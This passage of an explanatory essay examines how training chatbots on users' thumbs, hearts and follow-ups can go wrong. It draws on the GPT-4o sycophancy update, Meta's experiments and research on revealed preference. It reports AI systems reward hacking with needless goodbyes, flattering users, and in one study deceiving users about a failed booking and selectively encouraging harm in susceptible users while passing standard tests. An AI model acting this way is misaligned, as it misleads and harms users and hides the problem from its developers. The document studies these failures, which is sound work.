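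The method can also discount a message without discarding it entirely. If the user's next message is about something else, it barely changes the probabilities, so the advantages stay close to zero and the chatbot learns almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this when a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4. They sometimes saw slightly positive advantages after a change of subject, as though moving on were mild approval.

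They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from Shi and colleagues' collection, which keeps only the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations with signs of feedback. For comparison, they repeated the training with 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
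| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Random conversations neither harmed nor helped much, so the ones without feedback are still worth discarding. The method needs a chatbot that can make good use of a complaint. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell by 1.2 points on maths and coding. The method also produces no reward model that the developer could use to score responses to new prompts.

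A follow-up can still contain a request that applies only to one user, and the basic method would learn from it like any other. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each message into parts. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation of gravity, then corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests a poem. Every good answer would need the correct fact, so the chatbot learns it as default behaviour, using a version of the method above. The analogy is optional, so a second component learns when to add something like it. The poem is unrelated to the original answer, so it leads to no update. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) also trains an agent to match what it would have done after reading the user's next message, and adds a category and an explanation for each piece of feedback.

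None of this establishes whether a complaint is justified. If a user responds to a justified refusal by demanding an answer, the words of the refusal become less probable once the chatbot sees the demand, and training then weakens the refusal, much as the 572 complaints did in WildReward. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up, so that the chatbot could consider them when it reads the complaint, but have not tested this.

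## Balancing user feedback against other rewards

A company wants its chatbot to please users, but also to be accurate and refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore combine a reward model trained on user feedback with other reward models, such as one trained on annotators' judgements. According to *DVAO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, developers usually take a weighted sum of the rewards, much as social networks do when ranking posts.

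### Why a stated weight can mislead

The weights alone don't determine how much each reward influences the policy. GRPO, which compares a group of responses to the same prompt, takes each response's total reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. A reward that gives every response in the group the same score has no effect, however large its weight. The influence of a reward therefore depends on its spread as well:

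pull = weight × standard deviation of the reward among responses to the same prompt.

A reward's influence on training depends on its standard deviation as well as its weight. Suppose a developer gives the main reward a weight of 0.8 and a thumbs reward a weight of 0.2, intending the main reward to count four times as much. If the main reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the thumbs reward has a standard deviation of 2, the two count equally, because 0.8 × 0.5 and 0.2 × 2 are both 0.4. Training then treats an answer as average if it is one standard deviation above average on the main reward and one below on the thumbs reward.

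Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *MO-GRPO*. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's training signal is the reward's standard deviation after weighting, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Here the total has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57, so each reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the training signal, compared with 1 for the main reward alone. The correlation falls further if the rewards conflict, as when flattery earns thumbs-ups but lowers accuracy. If the correlation between the two rewards were −0.5, each would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the training signal.

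Ichihara and colleagues showed what can go wrong when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability scores tended to vary more. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained model's translations with its translations from before training.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original model |
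|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO with each reward normalised | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With ordinary GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It restated one English sentence in simpler English and scored 0.99 for readability. Two other models improved with ordinary GRPO but improved more with normalised rewards.

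The normalised version divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them up, so every reward has the same influence. *DVAO* describes a similar method, GDPO, that normalises first and then applies weights. In the example, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would then match each reward's actual influence, and the main reward's correlation with the training signal would rise from 0.71 to 0.97.

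Normalising has a drawback, because a small spread can be meaningful. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) points out that normalising erases the relative scale of the rewards, and divides them all by a common factor instead. Suppose every response to a harmless question is safe, and random error makes their safety scores differ by a hundredth of a point. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation would give that error as much influence as real differences in helpfulness.

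A developer can also leave the rewards as they are and monitor their pulls, which change as the policy learns. Once most responses do well on the main reward, their scores on it vary less. If the standard deviation of those scores fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the main reward's pull would fall to 0.2, half that of the thumbs reward, even with the weights unchanged.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter people, validate their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions on 27 April. On 28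 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations that week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

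OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

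Neither explanation includes the weights, the spread of the rewards, what the primary reward measured, or what happened when OpenAI trained the model without the thumbs reward. The invented example above shows how a new reward can weaken an old one by more than you would expect from its weight. Such an effect would fit OpenAI's account, but so would a thumbs reward whose weight was too large.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But other evidence suggests that the thumbs reward was not the only cause. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

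OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Staff called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Schechner and colleagues also report that engineers kept using this data in later updates, although some employees had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

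The favourable live test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's live tests count thumbs ratings, choices between answers and how much people use the chatbot. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up by flattering users should do well on such a test, so the test could not show that the thumbs reward was causing harm. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this candidate's answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had judged it too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Of the checks that did not depend on users' immediate reactions, only theirs raised a concern.

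Most of the changes OpenAI promised concerned how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if users liked the model. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some models early, and describe known limitations when announcing updates. OpenAI promised to change how it uses feedback only in its first explanation, where it said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, again without giving figures.

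OpenAI continued to use the signals. GPT-5, released in August 2025, includes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to *Introducing GPT‑5*, OpenAI continuously trains this router on measured correctness, users' preferences and when users switch models. This use seems less risky because the router only chooses which model writes the answer.

Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and explicitly linked this to rankings such as LM Arena's. When users protested the planned shutdown of GPT-4o in early 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had taken into account how much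 they liked its warmth in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These models let people choose a friendlier tone, so the company can satisfy those who want warmth without making it the default.

### Love reactions in Meta's assistant

Han and colleagues at Meta published their weights and compared versions of one chatbot that differed only in the weight on user feedback. They wanted a signal that was common enough to supply plenty of data, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They chose the love reaction (a heart), partly because it had the strongest link with retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting.

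Users' feedback on the first day was associated with later retention, after adjusting for how many prompts and image requests each person had made. If the share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in the share with thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share with thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

These effects are small. If 40% of users normally stayed, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 42%. That increase is associated with a 10-percentage-point difference in the rate of hearts, which is a hundred times the average rate. The comparison also cannot show that hearts, or the responses that earn them, make people stay, because someone who already likes the assistant may both leave more hearts and come back.

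The resulting reward model, trained on data with extra examples of hearts, tended to penalise justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot declines a request. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to filter out the records that caused this, but the bias barely changed. This may be because the model had learned to reward warm and encouraging language, which refusals usually lack, so removing some refusals from the data would not help much. The researchers kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward.

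They then trained three versions of a Llama chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but the weight on the love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so no response received a combined score and the formula for pull does not apply directly. The rewards competed only because they all changed the same model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

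| Weight on love reward | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Unnecessary refusals | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. The live test measured hearts but not retention. Even if the link between the two were entirely causal, the larger gain would raise the odds of users staying by only about 0.02%.

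Differences in reward score are more informative than the 4% and 16% losses in helpfulness that Han and colleagues report, because the score's zero point is arbitrary. A gap of 0.07 between two answers corresponds to annotators preferring the better one about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 to about 56%, so the loss at the higher weight is noticeable but moderate. Safety worsened by about the same amount at both weights, so reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 recovered most of the lost helpfulness but none of the lost safety.

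The clearest reward hacking occurred in the version that gave hearts the highest weight, which ended conversations unnecessarily with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Hearts often come at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye even when the conversation hadn't been pleasant. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

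Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. An extra 2% of messages contained a goodbye, and if each was twice as likely as usual to earn a heart, the total would rise by about 2%. The other 26 percentage points probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues considered the reward model useful only for improving tone and style, because it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

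In a weighted sum, a high enough love reward can always make up for a low helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest counting the love reward only when a response also scores well for helpfulness, though they have not tested this. A goodbye would then earn credit at the end of a conversation but not in reply to an unclear question.

### Meta's character chatbots

Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's AI characters, considered user signals unsuitable as direct rewards. Of the signals they modelled, thumbs-up and continuing the chat were the most reliable. Scores from the models of these two signals largely agreed with those from the preference model, a reward model trained on annotators' choices. But the team also found four biases that a policy could exploit.

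Users often left clarifying questions unrated and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the reward model learned to prefer long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a chat, where compliments and good wishes are common, so the model learned to reward flattery. It learned the shortcut of predicting ratings from the task, and it relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest response.

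In reinforcement learning, users' biases against questions and toward compliments seem more dangerous than biases from the task or the user's earlier mood. A policy can earn more reward by asking fewer questions and complimenting the user more, but it cannot change the task or the user's earlier mood.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the two signals only in rejection sampling, as additional scores for ranking the responses that might become training examples. The annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

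### The failure of version 12

Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of version 12, released in November 2024, as a reason not to use the signals directly. However, their warning sign came from the preference model, which was trained on data from annotators. It ranked version 12's responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. They concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model could not evaluate reliably.

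The table shows the preference model's ratings of all eight publicly released versions and the results of week-long live tests. Breadth measures how regularly people used the chatbots, and depth measures how much they used them if they used them at all.

| Version | Preferred, user prompts | Preferred, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
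| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

After version 12, Nie and colleagues adopted a rule that the preference model should favour a new version no more than 65% of the time. They write that later versions stayed within this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The internal prompts seem more informative, since the three versions with the lowest scores on them had the three worst results for breadth. However, with only eight versions and one clear failure, any threshold is close to a guess. Some versions also added features such as image generation, which may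 have affected the results.

Version 12 is therefore poor evidence against user signals in particular. Nie and colleagues say that their reward could combine the preference model with user-signal models, but they do not say whether the reward for version 12 did so. The case shows that a reward based on annotators' judgements can fail in a similar way. The user-signal models' scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so they do not seem to have been a clear warning sign either.

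### Choosing how much influence to give users

The most cautious option is not to train on users' reactions at all. Users may approve of responses that don't benefit them, and a model cannot learn to exploit a reward it never receives. A company can still use its logs to find faults. Nie and colleagues, for example, built training data from logged failures and collected extra preference pairs, which cut the share of English replies to Hindi speakers from 75% to 1.5% on their hard test set. However, annotators may not know what users need, and the company loses a direct measure of those needs.

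A company can also use feedback as a check before release. Han and colleagues had their love model score ten earlier chatbots on a fixed set of prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts during live tests. None of those chatbots had been trained directly to earn hearts. The correlation might be weaker for one that had, so the check is most trustworthy when the company doesn't also train on the signal.

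A check on how often users give hearts should be able to block a release but not justify one. A sharp fall in hearts suggests that something has gone wrong, but a rise could come from either better answers or flattery. OpenAI made the mistake of letting users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts. Choosing the candidate model that users like most also rewards flattery, even if none of the candidates was trained on user feedback.

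Selecting training examples gives users more influence. Developers can read the chosen responses before training on them, and each round can only favour responses that the chatbot already writes. If scores follow a normal distribution, picking the best of four responses raises the average score by about one standard deviation, but repeated selection can raise it much further. Han and colleagues trained by repeatedly picking the best of four responses, over about 10,000 steps, and still got the unnecessary goodbyes. Meta's character team rebuilt its training set only once per version and ranked responses mainly by annotators' preferences. These two choices probably protected its model more than selection did.

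Putting user feedback directly into the reward makes sense if the company wants to change something users can judge well, such as tone, and has other rewards for accuracy and safety. A small weight limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In Meta's test, the weight of 0.1 produced about a third of the gain in hearts and a little over a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells at that weight, but the share of messages containing "bye" nearly tripled. If the rewards score the same responses, the developer also has to measure how much each reward varies, because a reward that varies ten times as much as the main one has about as much influence even at a weight of 0.1.

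## Deciding which signals reflect genuine preferences

How much weight users' reactions should get depends on whether those reactions show what users want. Most recommender systems are built on the assumption that they do. The reasoning, which economists call revealed preference, is that people act on their preferences and companies record those actions, so a model that accurately predicts the records has learned the preferences.

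The records are the easiest part to test. Logs omit what users never saw and opinions they never expressed, and one action can have several motives. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) note in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people on Twitter sometimes liked a post to bookmark it or to end a conversation. Better logging and the corrections for missing feedback can fix some of these problems, but they cannot help if people act against their own preferences or if the chatbot changes what people approve of.

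### What a rating could measure

"Preference" can mean several things. Suppose Nora has quarrelled with her brother about a loan and asks a chatbot whether to send him an angry message. The chatbot tells her she is right and polishes the message, and she presses thumbs-up.

| Kind of preference | Question | Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval | Does she like the answer now? | Yes, it takes her side |
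| Reflective preference | What would she choose if she were calm and well informed? | A frank opinion before she sends anything |
| Judgement in hindsight | Is she glad of the answer afterwards? | No, her brother has stopped speaking to her |
| Welfare | Is her life better for it? | Probably not, unless the relationship was bad for her |

Nora's thumbs-up records only her momentary approval. For many requests this doesn't matter, since someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets one that works will be pleased at once and still pleased a month later. In personal matters, all four can diverge. Nora might remain glad that she sent the message because she never learns that she had misremembered the loan. Welfare is the hardest to measure, because people disagree about what makes a life go well and a chat log contains little evidence of it.

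### How more use can mean less value

People sometimes act against their own preferences, such as by finishing a bowl of crisps when they don't really want to. A host who took the empty bowl as a request for more would make things worse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically for media feeds. In the model, the company only wants to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

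The model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which plans ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. While the user still wants to be there, each item is worth v to her on average, and it costs her W, the value of what she could have done with the time instead. After each item there is a probability q that she wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but each item has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self and keeping her there for the next one. This gives

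average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers those she watched on impulse. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. She wants 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, so a session without impulsive viewing is worth 5.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
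|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.900 | 0.800 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.900 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Even harder | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of 14 items, but one is worth seven times as much to the user as the other. A company that looks only at session length cannot tell them apart. A session with the last feed would leave the user worse off, so her reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, keeps her away. A company that kept making its feed harder to put down would therefore see use rise steadily until people suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that if only p changes, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no net value.

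Suppose that raising p makes the feed harder to put down but also makes the items more enjoyable, so that v is 1.5 + p. Net value then peaks at 9.7, when p is 0.68 and sessions average 12 items. If the company kept raising p until sessions reached their maximum of 24 items, net value would fall to zero. Longer sessions therefore indicate higher net value only up to an average of 12 items, and the company can't identify that point from the session data.

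Meta's signal for continuing a chatbot conversation has the same ambiguity, because users may continue either because the conversation is useful or because it is hard to leave. Return visits seem more informative, because in the model the reflective self chooses whether to come back. But the user would come back to both 14-item feeds, and real people also open apps out of habit. The argument is theoretical, though Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

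### Chatbots that learn to shape the feedback

Revealed preference also assumes that what people want is fixed and that the chatbot only has to discover it. A chatbot can earn approval by misleading people as well as by helping them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests whether ordinary training would teach a chatbot to mislead people.

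The researchers started with a small Llama chatbot that had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers updated the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using KTO, which learns from single ratings instead of paired comparisons. They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
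|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style support | Encouragement to do what they wanted, such as taking drugs | To encourage them and leave out the risks |
| Booking travel with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after going ahead | To play down the harm so that more users went ahead |
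| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving properly with the others. It recognised the susceptible users from personal details in the conversation, even when those details did not describe them as gullible.

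A small minority of users is enough to teach a chatbot harmful behaviour because it can limit that behaviour to them. If 20 users in 1,000 reward harmful encouragement and 980 punish it, a chatbot that encourages everyone will get worse ratings overall. One that can recognise the 20 gets better ratings from them without getting worse ratings from everyone else. This targeted behaviour is also hard to detect. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of the susceptible users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

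Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing in safety training data, did little to reduce the harm even when that data made up 75% of the examples. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, so the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from borderline examples that passed.

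Because the users were simulated, the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour, and Williams and colleagues consider the conversations about trying something harmful unrealistic. They showed that ordinary training can find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, and they saw similar effects in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training on real users' reactions has since had milder results, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update and the needless goodbyes from Meta's assistant. These changes in tone affected users generally rather than targeting a susceptible group.

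### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

Researchers have also studied what real users approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of them worked. They define disempowerment as a person ending up with false beliefs, making value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript seldom shows whether this happened, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each conversation's potential for it as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for false beliefs would be severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a government plot. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs.

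To gauge users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from the previous year that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. This was true for false beliefs, value judgements and actions, and the patterns were consistent across subjects.

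These ratings do not show that people like being disempowered. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. In its summary of the study, Anthropic also cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical and tend to pick conversations that went very well or very badly. A potentially harmful conversation may also do no harm. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message to their sister and gets one they can send unchanged may have good reason to be pleased. Claude's severity ratings were also imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the researchers' cutoff fell between mild and moderate, so an error of one level could put a conversation on the wrong side of it.

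Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They created 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose the best from groups of different sizes.

A preference model that penalised disempowering responses would choose them less often when picking from larger groups. If 60% of responses are disempowering, for example, a model that always avoids them would choose one only when every option is disempowering, which happens in 13% of groups of four. The real preference model chose disempowering responses about as often from large groups as from small ones. It did not strongly favour them, although users' ratings might have suggested it would. Even so, training on its scores would not reliably discourage them. The AI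 grader that labelled the responses was noisy, and sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best".

Experiments can provide the comparison that the thumbs data lack. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to support them or to disapprove.

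An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the ratings from two of the experiments. The table shows how a sycophantic reply changed people's answers compared with the other reply.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
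| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |

People gave better ratings to the sycophantic AI, which made them less willing to repair the relationship. If making amends was the right thing to do, they rated the worse reply higher. The difference in quality ratings was only about half a point on a seven-point scale, but a small difference is enough to train a reward model to rank flattering answers higher if it is consistent. Participants also described the sycophantic AI as objective about as often as the other one, so they do not seem to have noticed the flattery.

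The experiments probably overstate how much people like flattery. In the live conversations, the alternative chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may prefer support to condemnation and still like a balanced answer better than either. Other people had judged who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had done so for the participants' own conflicts, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have been at fault.

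### Why more behaviour would not settle the question

A developer might hope to resolve these doubts by collecting more data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this cannot work if the data consist only of behaviour. What people do depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner, a rule that turns preferences into actions, mistakes included:

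behaviour = planner(preferences).

The developer sees only the behaviour in the log, and for any set of preferences, however strange, some planner would turn those preferences into exactly that behaviour.

Reward models infer preferences from choices by assuming a planner, which is a rule for how preferences lead to choices. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people choose what they prefer, apart from random errors. If a user picks flattering answers over frank ones 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1, at least three explanations fit that pattern.

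| Explanation | Her real preference for flattery | What her errors do | Resulting difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers flattery | +1.0 | Nothing systematic | +1.0 |
| She prefers frankness, but flattery tempts her | −0.5 | Add 1.5 | +1.0 |
| She prefers frankness, but tends to pick what she likes less | −1.0 | Reverse the sign | +1.0 |

The last explanation is absurd, but her choices are just as compatible with it as with the others.

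Scientists often prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it, and argue that the simplest explanations of human behavior are useless for inferring preferences. One such explanation is that people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes, and another is that they want nothing and follow fixed rules. A realistic account of human biases would take a longer program, and reversing both the preferences and the planner (the process that turns preferences into actions) would make that program hardly any longer. These arguments are partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

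The result holds even if the developer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Inferring preferences also requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, for example that someone who regrets a purchase probably should not have made it. Kleinberg and colleagues made one when they treated the reflective self's preferences as the genuine ones. Developers can still infer preferences from behaviour, but they have to decide which evidence of error to trust, because the logged behaviour alone does not determine this.

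### Inferring value from one trusted signal

A developer can choose one signal whose meaning seems clear, called the anchor, and use it to work out what the other signals mean. In their Twitter study, Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button on recommended notifications as the anchor, and explicitly assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

In the simplest version, whether someone presses the button depends only on whether they value the notification. If users value half of all notifications, then

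chance that the user values it, given a behaviour = 1 − 0.5 × (rate of "See less often" after that behaviour / overall rate of "See less often").

Suppose people press the button on 1% of all notifications, on 0.1% of those they retweet, and on 1.4% of those they click. A retweet then implies a 95% chance that the user values the notification, but a click implies only a 30% chance.

The figure for clicks is misleading, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is before they dismiss it. The full method allows for this by letting the chance of pressing the button depend on earlier behaviour as well as on value. It makes three assumptions about the anchor:

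- It carries information about value, whatever else the user has done.
- It does not lead to any of the other behaviours.
- Once a user has pressed it, the actions that led up to it reveal nothing more about value.

The full method also requires estimates of how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. Milli and colleagues made these estimates from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed nobody valued, and notifications its algorithm had chosen, half of which they assumed users valued. If people click on 5% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, they must click on 15% of the ones they value, because the average of 5% and 15% is 10%. When a user clicks on a chosen notification, there is then a 75% chance that they value it.

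In this example, the figure for clicks comes entirely from assumptions about the algorithm, not from the anchor. Milli and colleagues warn that such estimates need care, because an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more of them without offering anything more valuable.

They fitted three versions to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. The table gives the estimated chance that a user valued a notification after each behaviour. Most of the zeros in the first column were originally negative estimates, which the researchers replaced because a probability can't be negative.

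| Behaviour | Signals unrelated except through value | Some signals depend on others | "See less often" also depends on opening or clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned off notifications | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clicked in the app | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 0% | 44% | 69% |
| Watched a video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 0% | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 36% | 57% | 93% |

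Milli and colleagues preferred the last version because it matched their expectations. Every behaviour except turning off notifications raised the estimated chance of value above the initial 50%, and replies counted for more than clicks. This agreement makes the results plausible but doesn't show that they are right, especially as the researchers added the final links after seeing that the estimates without them looked wrong.

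The figure for replies may be misleading, because people often reply to posts that make them angry. Someone absorbed in an argument is unlikely to press "See less often", so the anchor may not capture the harm. Pressing the button is also a reaction in the moment, so any bias in such reactions affects the method too.

A chatbot company would need its own trusted signal for judging other feedback. A thumbs-up would be a poor choice for personal advice because people tend to rate flattery highly. A report that a program crashed or that a booking did not exist would be strong evidence of a bad answer, but such reports would cover only the faults that users discover.

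### Asking people later

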